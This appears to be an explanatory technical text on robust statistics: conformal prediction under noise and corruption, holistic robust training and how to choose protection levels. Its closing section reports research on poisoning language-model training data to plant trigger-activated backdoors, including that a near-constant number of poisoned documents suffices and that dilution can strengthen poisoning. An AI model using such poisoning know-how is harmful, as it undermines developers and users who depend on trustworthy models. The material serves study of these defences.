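Because Chen and colleagues assume random errors, they need no limit on the size of any single error, and they can recover the true relationship from a long record if the working model is correct. A worst-case method cannot narrow its answer this way because it must allow for errors that all point in the same direction.

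The random-error assumption rules out an adversary who sees the data. Classical error, for example, requires N to be independent of the true input and of the response noise. This fails if someone understates only the incomes of households that spend a lot on food, or if a respondent rounds high incomes down.

The MMD step limits the influence of false responses, whatever their source, but step 2 runs first and uses an ordinary likelihood. With normal response noise, one enormous false response can distort the working model's θ and therefore the simulated inputs at every data point. Chen and colleagues note that a more robust simulation step could replace step 2 if it meets the same convergence conditions. They list as open problems guarantees against adversarial corruption and the best achievable error rates when corruption and measurement error occur together.

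## Prediction sets that stay valid under both kinds of error

A cost predictor bounds an average over many cases. Someone who acts on a single forecast often needs a range of answers that probably contains the true one. *Conformal prediction* produces such ranges from almost any model. Its usual version works as follows:

1. Fit the model on one part of the data and hold out the rest.
2. Give each held-out example a *score* that is high when the model does badly on it. For a numerical forecast, the score can be the absolute error.
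3. Sort the scores and pick a threshold near the top of the list.
4. For a new case, output every answer whose score would be at or below the threshold.

Suppose a model forecasts the next value on the gauge, and its errors on 19 held-out examples, in order, are

0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.1, 2.6, 3.5

We use the 16th score, 1.8, as the threshold so that the *prediction set* contains the true value 80% of the time. If the forecast for a new case is 4, the set runs from 2.2 to 5.8. This works because a new case from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 scores, including its own, so it has a 16 in 20 chance of scoring no higher than the 16th. In general, for n scores and a permitted miss rate ε, the threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

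*Coverage* is the probability that the set contains the true answer. The argument doesn't depend on any property of the model, so a poor model has the same coverage as a good one, but its errors are larger and its sets are wider. For a classifier, the set is a list of labels, and a common score is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a label.

### How each error lowers coverage

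The guarantee fails if the new cases differ from the held-out ones. Suppose noise can raise every new score by up to 0.5. Cases that would have scored 1.4, 1.6 or 1.8 could then exceed the threshold of 1.8. If the true scores followed the list exactly, coverage could fall from 16/19, or 84%, to 13/19, or 68%. Raising the threshold by 0.5 restores the guarantee. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) presents a defence of this kind, which protects coverage against the worst bounded change to each new input.

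If a tenth of the new cases are corrupted and may be anything, all of them can score above the threshold, however high it is, and coverage falls from 84% to 74%. To keep 80% coverage after this loss, the threshold must cover 90% of ordinary cases, which means using the 18th score, 2.6.

### A threshold for both errors

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025) combine the two remedies in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*. They assume that the new cases come from a distribution in the Lévy-Prokhorov set around the old one, so all but a share α of the cases move by at most ρ.

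Each case, such as a photograph made up of thousands of numbers, has a single number as its score. If the score changes by at most k for each unit of change in the data, then a case that moves by at most ρ has a score that moves by at most kρ. The share of cases whose scores move farther is still at most α. The distribution of new scores therefore lies in a Lévy-Prokhorov set around the distribution of old scores, with limits kρ and α. This step can make the method more cautious than necessary, because the set may include score distributions that no permitted change in the data could produce. From here on, ρ is the limit on the shift in the scores.

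The worst cases then have short formulas:

worst coverage of a threshold q = share of old scores at or below q − ρ, minus α

smallest safe threshold = quantile of the old scores at level 1 − ε + α, plus ρ

An adversary reaches these limits by raising every score by ρ and then moving a share α of them from just below the threshold to above it.

The first formula also follows from the earlier one for the worst average loss if a miss counts as a loss of 1 and a hit as 0. The inflated loss is then 1 for every score above q − ρ, and the largest possible loss is also 1, so the worst miss rate is the share of scores above q − ρ, plus α. Because a miss counts as 1 however far off it is, the method needs no limit on the possible values, unlike the estimates of average loss.

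The next table applies the formulas to the 19 scores, with ρ = 0.5, α = 0.1 and a target of 80%. The last column assumes that the old scores follow the list exactly and that both errors occur.

| Protection against | Threshold | Set for a forecast of 4 | Worst coverage under both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.8 | 2.2 to 5.8 | 58% |
| Noise | 2.3 | 1.7 to 6.3 | 74% |
| Corruption | 2.6 | 1.4 to 6.6 | 79% |
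| Both | 3.1 | 0.9 to 7.1 | 85% |

Noise raises the threshold by 0.5, corruption raises it by 0.8, and both together raise it by 1.3. The combined increase always equals the sum of the separate increases, whereas for the average loss it was smaller than the sum.

The joint threshold's coverage in the table exceeds its 80% target because the threshold also allows for the small sample. Aolaritei and colleagues prove that if the threshold is the score of rank j plus ρ, coverage is at least j/(n + 1) − α. In the example, this bound is 18/20 − 0.1, or exactly 80%. The formula they recommend uses a rank one higher than the theorem requires. That would raise the threshold here from 3.1 to 4.0, but it makes little difference with a thousand scores.

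The number of coordinates in the data doesn't appear in this guarantee, whereas the bound for the holistic predictor required more photographs than anyone could collect. Conformal prediction is easier because the model is already fixed, and the held-out data are used only to set one numerical threshold.

The corrupted fraction α must be smaller than the permitted miss rate. If a tenth of new cases may take any value, no finite threshold can guarantee more than 90% coverage. The limit is stricter when there are few scores: with the 19 scores and a target of 80%, the threshold becomes infinite once α exceeds 0.15.

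### Tests on shifted images

Aolaritei and colleagues tested the method with a 90% coverage target on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on photographs from a thousand categories (ImageNet). They calibrated on clean images, then added random noise to every pixel of the test images and changed a share of the labels. The three settings combined noise of up to 0.25, 0.5 and 1 with 1%, 2.5% and 5% of labels changed, respectively.

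Ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as the errors grew. The joint method and a method based on the chi-square divergence both stayed at or above the target coverage in every setting. Like KL divergence, the chi-square divergence compares probabilities without accounting for distance. The joint method's prediction sets were much smaller than the chi-square method's for the digits and about the same size for the photographs. The researchers had to tune the chi-square method separately for each setting but used one rule for the joint method throughout.

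That rule set α to the share of changed labels and ρ to twice the noise limit. The factor of two replaces k, the steepest rate at which the score can change. Aolaritei and colleagues found that estimates of k made the sets larger than needed, and that two was enough in all their tests. The theorem would require a proven value of k, so the coverage they report is supported only by experiment.

They also used iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs in which the test images come from cameras in new positions. Nobody knows how much of that shift is noise and how much is corruption, so they tried a grid of values, with ρ from 0 to 2 and α from 0 to 0.02. Many combinations reached 90% coverage, and a higher limit on one allowed a lower limit on the other. The smallest sets that reached the target listed about 7 of the 182 possible labels. However, finding those combinations requires labeled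 photographs from the new cameras.

### Coverage for the sample at hand

The guarantee so far is an average over all possible held-out samples. A particular sample can give a threshold that is too low, and coverage then stays below the target for as long as that threshold is used. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this on unaltered ImageNet photographs in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Ordinary conformal prediction averaged 90.1% coverage, but only 55% of the held-out samples gave a threshold that reached 90%.

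They strengthen the joint method so that a chosen share 1 − β of samples gives the target coverage. This raises the quantile level by another √(log(1/β)/(2n)), which is 0.034 for n = 1000 scores and β = 0.1. The correction needs more data: with ε − α = 0.1, as in the gauge example, the threshold is infinite for fewer than 135 scores. Replacing it with the exact binomial calculation that Long and colleagues give for unshifted data would lower this minimum to 22 scores, by the same proof.

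Their tests also include a method that protects against noise alone and applies the same correction for the sample. In the first test, the new cases are ImageNet photographs with mild motion blur. The second test uses nuScenes, a collection of recorded traffic. The predictor estimates where a vehicle will be in six seconds by assuming it keeps its speed and heading. The held-out vehicles drive straight and the new ones turn, so the errors are much larger for the new vehicles. Every held-out sample has a thousand examples, and the target is 90% coverage in 90% of samples.

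| Method | Photographs: mean coverage | Photographs: samples reaching 90% | Photographs: labels in the set (median) | Vehicles: mean coverage | Vehicles: samples reaching 90% | Vehicles: radius of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 | 66.9% | 0% | 20.3 m |
| Noise only | 94.8% | 100% | 4.4 | 91.8% | 96.6% | 31.1 m |
| Joint, Aolaritei and colleagues | 90.7% | 74.5% | 2.5 | 90.5% | 65.7% | 30.2 m |
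| Joint, Long and colleagues | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 | 96.9% | 100% | 36.7 m |

The version by Aolaritei and colleagues achieves its guaranteed average coverage with the smallest sets of the three protected methods. The noise-only method met the stricter target in both tests, with smaller sets than the stronger joint method. This comparison depends on the chosen limits, because the joint method covered far more cases than the target required. Still, these two tests give no reason to prefer joint protection when the shift mostly changes values by a limited amount, and Long and colleagues recommend the noise-only method in that case.

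The noise-only method had one drawback on the photographs: in 3% of trials, its prediction set listed all thousand labels. The score there is 1 minus the label's probability, so it can't exceed 1, and in those trials adding ρ pushed the threshold above 1. A variant of the joint method that also handles sampling error by adding a fixed amount to the threshold listed every label in 34% of trials. On the vehicles, where the error has no upper limit, the same variant met the target with a radius of 33.1 m, smaller than that of the other joint method that met it.

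### False data among the held-out examples

Errors in the held-out data can also make the threshold wrong. The joint threshold also covers these errors if they enter at the source, because the Lévy-Prokhorov limits are the same in both directions. If false examples are mixed in at random, as in Huber's contamination model, much less protection is needed. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that the miss rate on clean new cases then rises from ε to at most ε/(1 − α). For ε = 0.2 and α = 0.1, the limit is 22%, compared with 30% if an adversary can choose which examples to replace.

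In the worst mixture, the false examples all have low scores. They make up a tenth of the list, so the fifth of the list above the threshold is entirely clean and contains 0.2/0.9, or 22%, of the clean examples. False examples with high scores instead raise the threshold and make the sets wider than necessary. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (2024) reports considerable excess coverage from this cause and offers a correction that produces much narrower intervals.

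Zhang, Zhang and He (2026), in *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination*, calculate the full range of possible thresholds. In a long record with the same ε and α, the ordinary threshold can fall anywhere between the 78% and 89% quantiles of the clean scores. The effect on interval length is largest where scores near the threshold are sparse. False data in the part used for fitting leave coverage intact, since the guarantee holds for any model, but they can also change the length, and more data removes neither effect on length.

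Defending against an attacker who edits the finished data set requires a different method. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) combines classifiers trained on separate parts of the data. It then calibrates several prediction sets on separate parts of the held-out examples and keeps the labels that appear in a majority of those sets.

### Setting the two limits

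If the limits are too low, the coverage formula gives the possible loss of coverage. With the joint threshold of 3.1, worst-case coverage falls from 85% to 75% if a fifth of the new cases are corrupted instead of a tenth. Each extra percentage point of corruption lowers it by one point. If the noise is 1.0 instead of 0.5, worst-case coverage falls from 85% to 79%. The loss from noise depends on how many scores lie just below the threshold, so it could be much larger for another list of scores.

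Long and colleagues observed such losses on photographs with noise, blur or fog at five levels of severity. They chose ρ = 0.002 and α = 0.02 so that the method of Aolaritei and colleagues would reach 90% average coverage at the mildest level. With these limits, the stronger joint method met its target at the two mildest levels for all three kinds of damage, but did worse as the severity rose. The coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell from 87% under the mildest noise to 50% under the strongest.

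Limits that are too high make the sets larger. For the photographs, the number of labels grew steeply with ρ and more slowly with α, because the score has an upper limit. Long and colleagues therefore advise keeping ρ small for such scores and relying mainly on α. For the vehicles, the choice of ρ and α hardly mattered, since every combination that reached 90% average coverage gave a radius of 30 to 31 m.

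Some researchers estimate the shift from new data. In simulated driving, *When Environments Shift* estimates a noise limit from a few recorded runs under the new conditions or, if there are none, from the most similar known conditions. With no allowance for corruption, its sets met the 90% coverage target in all ten test environments. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses unlabeled new data and bounds the total loss of coverage by the maximum density of the scores times the Wasserstein distance between the old and new scores.

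The guarantees above treat ρ and α as known, but an estimated limit can be too low. Long and colleagues list as an open problem how to estimate both from data and include the estimation error in the guarantee.

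## Tests on real data and the choice of protection levels

The holistic predictor requires two maxima, the inflated loss of each example and the largest possible loss, but no formula gives them for a neural network. In *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, Bennouna and colleagues approximate both to turn the predictor into a training method, which they tested on images in 2023.

### Training a network against all three errors

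*Holistic robust training* goes through the data in small batches and repeats three steps for each batch:

1. For every example, run the gradient search from adversarial training to find a change of at most ρ that makes the loss as high as possible.
2. Enter these losses into the convex program described in the section on sampling error, with the chosen α and r. The solution gives each example a weight.
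3. Adjust the network to lower the weighted average of the losses.

Adversarial training leaves out step 2 and weights all examples equally. Suppose that after step 1 a batch of ten images has four losses of 0.5, four of 1.5 and two of 2.5, the same as the inflated losses on the gauge. With equal weights, the average is 1.3. Step 2, with α = 0.1 and r = 0.05, gives the two images with the highest loss 44% of the weight together instead of 20%, the middle four 36%, and the four with the lowest loss 20%. This raises the average to 1.74.

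On the gauge, the same settings gave 2.43, because a true value of 10 would cause a loss of 6. The largest possible loss is unknown during training, so the method uses the largest one in the batch, here 2.5. The gradient search can also stop short of the true maximum. Either problem can make the estimate too low, so the proven guarantee doesn't apply to the trained network. In the tests with all three errors, the training loss was still usually above the loss on new images, unlike with the other methods.

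The extra step adds little training time on large networks, because the size of the convex program depends only on the number of examples in a batch. For the standard network in these tests, one pass through the data took 2.75 minutes, compared with 2.60 for adversarial training alone. Adversarial training is itself slow, since a pass without any defence took 0.24 minutes. On two larger tasks, the extra step added 3% and 5% to the time for adversarial training. On a small network for handwritten digits, however, it made training more than four times slower.

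### The 2023 image tests

Bennouna and colleagues ran their main tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. They trained on a random quarter of the data to create sampling error, changed 10% of the training labels to a random wrong class to corrupt the data, and altered each test image with a gradient search to add noise. They ran ten trials of each combination and compared the holistic method with methods that each protect against a single threat, including the voting defence mentioned earlier, which trains separate networks on parts of the data. The table gives average error rates on the test images.

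| Training method | All data, no errors | All data, altered test images | Quarter of data, flipped labels | Quarter of data, altered test images | All three errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 9.0% | 18.5% | 25.3% | 33.0% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial training | 10.6% | 20.2% | 30.1% | 33.8% | 40.6% |
| Adversarial training with voting | 18.6% | 27.8% | 37.0% | 47.1% | 45.2% |
| Voting | 15.6% | 39.2% | 35.4% | 50.3% | 49.6% |
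| Total variation DRO | 9.8% | 40.8% | 25.3% | 43.9% | 50.6% |
| KL-based DRO | 9.0% | 38.1% | 28.4% | 43.9% | 49.9% |
| No defence | 9.4% | 35.4% | 28.8% | 43.9% | 52.2% |

When all three errors were present, the holistic method's error rate was 4 points below that of adversarial training and nearly 16 points below that of an unprotected network. When only the test images were altered (second column), both defences against corrupted labels did worse than no defence, which supports the claim that protection against one threat can do harm under another.

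Adding the voting defence to adversarial training also raised the error, from 40.6% to 45.2%. Bennouna and colleagues suggest that the two defences may interact badly. A likely reason is that voting leaves each network with too few images. Splitting a quarter of CIFAR-10 (12,500 images) into five parts gives each network only 2,500. Even on the full, clean dataset, voting raised the error from 9.4% to 15.6%. Adversarial training is especially prone to overfitting, so having fewer images per network probably harms it more than ordinary training.

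Much of the holistic method's success comes from tuning that switches off unneeded protection. With flipped labels and a quarter of the data, its score equals that of total variation DRO, one of its special cases. The two also have the same error in their worst trial, 27.1%, so the tuning procedure probably selected that special case every time. Joint protection made a clear difference when all three errors were present. With only scarce data and altered images, the holistic method beat adversarial training by 0.8 points, which may be chance. Both voting methods scored slightly better after flipped labels were added to that combination, so the averages seem to vary by a point or two for reasons unrelated to the defences.

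It is also surprising that total variation DRO helps against flipped labels, because a mislabeled image tends to have a high loss and this method gives high-loss images more weight. It may help because it also drops the images that the network already fits best, which keeps the network from becoming ever more confident about them, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this. In separate tests with up to 25% of the labels flipped, a suitable α lowered the loss on new images, but too large an α raised it.

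Several features of the tests limit what one can conclude from them. Bennouna and colleagues tested their own method, on one type of network and two standard image collections. The label errors were random, whereas an attacker would choose which labels to change. The alterations to the test images were so small that, spread evenly over an image, they would change each color value by less than half a step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. The team chose this size because stronger alterations caused training to fail when combined with the other two errors.

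The comparison of training times also leaves out tuning. The holistic method has three levels to set, and the researchers tried four values of each, which meant training 64 networks, compared with four for adversarial training. Including this search, the holistic method took roughly 17 times as long.

### Does it prevent overfitting?

The theorem described earlier suggests why adversarial training overfits. To see whether the r setting reduces this overfitting, Bennouna and colleagues repeated a 2020 experiment by Rice, Wong and Kolter, in which each color value in an image could change by up to 8 steps on a 256-step scale. They trained for 200 passes through the data and measured the error on altered test images.

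| Training method | Error after the last pass | Lowest error during training |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 53.9% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial training, stopped early | 46.9% | 46.7% |
| Holistic, with α = 0 | 49.6% | 47.8% |

Protection against sampling error removed most of the deterioration late in training. But stopping adversarial training early gave a lower error than the holistic method reached at any time. Bennouna and colleagues reply that the error changes quickly around its minimum, so it may be hard to stop at the right moment, especially with less data. A user who can stop reliably has no reason, based on this test, to prefer the holistic method.

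### Health records and share prices

The 2025 revision of *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, by Bennouna and colleagues, adds two applications to the tests on standard image collections. In one, they train neural networks on healthcare data with noise, labeling errors and few examples, the same combination as in the image tests. The other is a portfolio problem, where the difficulty comes from changes in the market rather than from errors added on purpose.

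An earlier version of the paper gives detailed results for the portfolios. Bennouna and colleagues picked 100 stocks from the S&P 500 and used their returns over periods of 30 trading days. Each method chose a portfolio from 90 days of data, and they measured its returns over the next 60 days. For each method, they chose among 2,000 settings by taking the one with the highest average return on the last fifth of the training days, then refitted on all 90. They repeated this test ten times over the period from May 2021 to December 2022.

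| Method | Average 30-day return | Average of the worst 20% of returns | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | +0.95% | −11.66% | 10.41% |
| Average return with a CVaR penalty | +0.15% | −11.53% | 9.53% |
| Wasserstein DRO | −0.08% | −11.26% | 9.25% |
| Average return with a variance penalty | −0.77% | −12.57% | 9.56% |
| KL-based DRO | −1.09% | −14.02% | 10.40% |

The holistic method had the highest average return and Wasserstein DRO had the lowest risk on both measures, but this is weak evidence that either method is better. The ten test periods overlap and together cover 330 trading days, the equivalent of eleven separate 30-day periods. The returns have a standard deviation of about 10%, so an average over eleven periods has a typical error of about 3 percentage points. Portfolios traded on the same days share part of that error, but the holistic method's lead of 0.8 points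 could still easily be due to chance. Each return is also measured over the previous 30 trading days, so the returns in the first half of every test period partly cover days already used for training.

Bennouna and colleagues also plotted risk against return for all 2,000 settings in a single test period. The best holistic settings beat the best settings of nearly every other method, but many other holistic settings did worse than the other methods. An investor has to choose the protection levels before seeing the results, so the benefit depends on how well they can make that choice.

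### Tests of Wasserstein methods and outlier-resistant methods

Nietert and colleagues tested outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO on simple regression and classification tasks, where it did better than ordinary Wasserstein DRO on contaminated data. Their regressions used the false points described earlier, which can lie so far from the clean data that the variance limit removes nearly all their weight. False points just inside the limit would test the method harder.

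*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rival method and tests it on regression with outliers. The method's ambiguity set contains the distributions under which every decision's average loss exceeds its reference average by at most a fixed amount. The estimate for a decision therefore cannot exceed its reference average by more than that amount, however far the false points lie from the rest. Protection against outliers has to come from a reference average that resists them. The paper reports strong results against existing methods, but the method's designers ran the comparison themselves, as with the holistic tests.

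Simulations in *Distributionally Robust PCA with Data-Adaptive Wasserstein Geometry* (2026) also show a difference between the two kinds of protection. The paper proposes a method for principal component analysis that guards against shifts within a Wasserstein distance. When the training data were contaminated, older methods that discount outliers did very well. The paper describes this as expected, because those methods are designed to recover the main directions of the clean data, while the Wasserstein method is designed to limit the loss on shifted data.

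According to *Noise Tolerance of Distributionally Robust Learning*, Wasserstein DRO doesn't make a regression more robust to measurement noise when the fitted function is not convex or can change arbitrarily fast. The paper instead uses the Wasserstein distance as the loss in training and reports competitive results on physics problems and data from an electric grid.

Protection against one kind of error can also help against another. *Mitigating the Impact of Labeling Errors on Training via Rockafellian Relaxation* (2024) reweights the training examples to reduce the effect of wrong labels. In its experiments, the trained networks were robust to many wrong labels and, to some extent, to altered inputs as well. Whether protection against one threat fails under another therefore depends on the method, as the theoretical results on filtering showed.

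### Why the data cannot supply the levels

Someone has to set the protection levels for all these methods, and the record alone can't determine them. The ten gauge readings are equally consistent with an exact gauge and with one that has ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.1. At x = 4, the loss is 0.8 in the first case and may be 1.85 in the second. A longer record with the same proportions wouldn't distinguish between the two.

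Information about ρ and α has to come from elsewhere. An engineer can find a limit on the noise by calibrating the gauge against a better instrument. An auditor can estimate the corrupted fraction, α, by comparing a random sample of records with the original documents. If 300 checks find no false record, α is below 1% with 95% confidence, because if 1% of the records were false, 300 checks would find none only 4.9% of the time. This works even if an attacker chose the false records, as long as the attacker couldn't predict the sample or alter the originals.

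Unlike ρ and α, the sampling level r can be checked by splitting the record, because differences between random parts of it reveal sampling error. With ρ and α set to zero, one can repeatedly split the record randomly, compute the estimate from one part, and count how often it falls below the average loss on the other. Both parts contain the same kinds of noise and false readings, so the check covers only sampling error. The second part has to be large, or its own sampling error will distort the count.

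If we ignore the constant in the holistic guarantee, a failure probability of 5% requires r = 3/n, which is 0.03 for a hundred readings. For 12,500 images, the required r is 0.00024, but the smallest positive value in the image tests was 0.05. In those tests, r was a setting to tune for good performance and had no direct meaning as a probability.

### What validation can and cannot do

The usual way to tune a method is *validation*, which means fitting the model with several settings on part of the data and keeping the setting that does best on the held-back rest. Bennouna and colleagues held back 30% of the training data in the image tests. When they had flipped labels, the held-back images came from the same corrupted data.

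Validation can still work here because the flips were random. If a tenth of the labels change to a random wrong class, a network with a true error rate e has an expected validation error of about 0.1 + 0.89e. True error rates of 36.6% and 40.6% then appear as 42.5% and 46.1%. Both are too high, but the better network still has the lower error.

Systematic errors can reverse the ranking. Suppose every photograph of a cat on a sofa is labeled as a dog, and these photographs make up a tenth of both the training and validation data. A network that correctly recognizes these cats can then score up to 10 percentage points lower in validation than one that has learned the false rule. A larger validation set with the same errors makes the wrong choice more certain.

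Noise that shifts all readings in the same direction causes the same problem. The engineer's instrument, for example, shows 4.5 for beams with a true strength of 4. On held-back readings, a load limit of 4.5 has no loss and a limit of 4 has a loss of 0.5, so validation leads the engineer to choose no protection against noise, and every beam then collapses. Validating with the inflated loss doesn't solve this, because that loss rises with ρ whether or not the noise is real.

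Validation is more useful when the held-back cases are more like the new cases than the training cases are. In the portfolio study, the held-back days came after the training days, so they contained some of the market's drift. But they covered only one past shift, which helps only if the next shift is similar. A small set of carefully checked examples from the new conditions would be better than a large held-back portion of a corrupted record.

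### What too much protection costs

When the levels are unknown, setting them all high as a precaution can raise the estimate substantially. For the gauge at x = 4, with a hundred readings, ρ = 0.5, α = 0.1 and r = 0.05, the holistic estimate is 2.43. Doubling r raises it to 2.72, doubling ρ to 2.83 and doubling α to 3.06. Doubling all three raises it to 3.66, about 50% higher. Overstating the corrupted fraction raises the estimate most here, because each additional hidden reading may lie at the far end of the range.

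With too much protection, a forecaster who sets money aside leaves some of it idle. In the engineer's beam problem, too high an α led to a recommendation to put no load on any beam. In the image tests, when the data had no errors, voting raised the error rate by about 6 points and adversarial training raised it by about 1.

In Nietert and colleagues' analysis of outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO, upper limits on the noise, the corrupted fraction α and the variance of the clean data are enough for a guarantee, but the bound on excess risk grows with those limits. The corruption term is proportional to √α, for instance, so a limit on α four times too high doubles that term. Knowing the noise size and either α or the variance limit, each up to a constant factor, is necessary and sufficient to match the guarantee for known levels.

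A bound on the variance of the clean data can replace knowledge of the fraction of false data, and vice versa. Suppose there is no noise, and 90% of a long record is at 0 and 10% is at 10. If the clean data have a variance of at most 1, no more than about 1% of them can be at 10, so at least 9.1% of the record must be false. If we know instead that a tenth of the record is false, we can discard the most distant tenth and measure the spread of the rest. If we know neither, the tens may all be false, or they may all be genuine and the variance 9. The noise size has no such substitute, because a shift shared by all the readings leaves their spread unchanged.

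### Poisoned training data for language models

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from websites that outsiders can edit. The methods above would describe an attack on this text by α, the share of it that is false. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on this share. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave the larger ones more text. They mixed in documents designed to make a model misbehave whenever a particular trigger appeared in its input.

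About 250 false documents had a similar effect on models of every size tested, although the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, these documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the required number stays nearly constant, the dangerous share shrinks as the training data grow, so no fixed α separates safe from unsafe. A limit on the number of false documents describes this threat better than a limit on their share.

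The voting defence can guarantee protection against a given number of corrupted documents, because each document can affect only the part of the data that contains it. But 250 documents could affect 250 parts, so a developer would have to train at least 501 separate models, each on a small fraction of the text, to be sure that most were unaffected.

A correct α wouldn't solve the problem either, because the guarantees in earlier sections limit an *average* loss. On the gauge, a corrupted fraction of 0.00016% raises the estimate by about 0.00001. That estimate can be valid even for a poisoned model, because the model's average loss hardly changes if the trigger almost never occurs in ordinary use. If one request in a million contains the trigger and a guarantee limits the average loss to 1, the average loss on requests with the trigger could still be as high as a million. An attacker who knows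 the trigger can also use it in every request, and the average loss over ordinary users is a poor measure of the loss on those requests.

Clarke and colleagues (November 2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that in small models, adding clean, contrasting data can cause poisoned data that has little effect alone to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior set off by a trigger. The added data lower the corrupted fraction, and in the worst-case theory a smaller α never raises the estimate, because the smaller ambiguity set lies inside the larger one. But the effect of a particular set of poisoned examples also depends on what the model learns from the clean ones.
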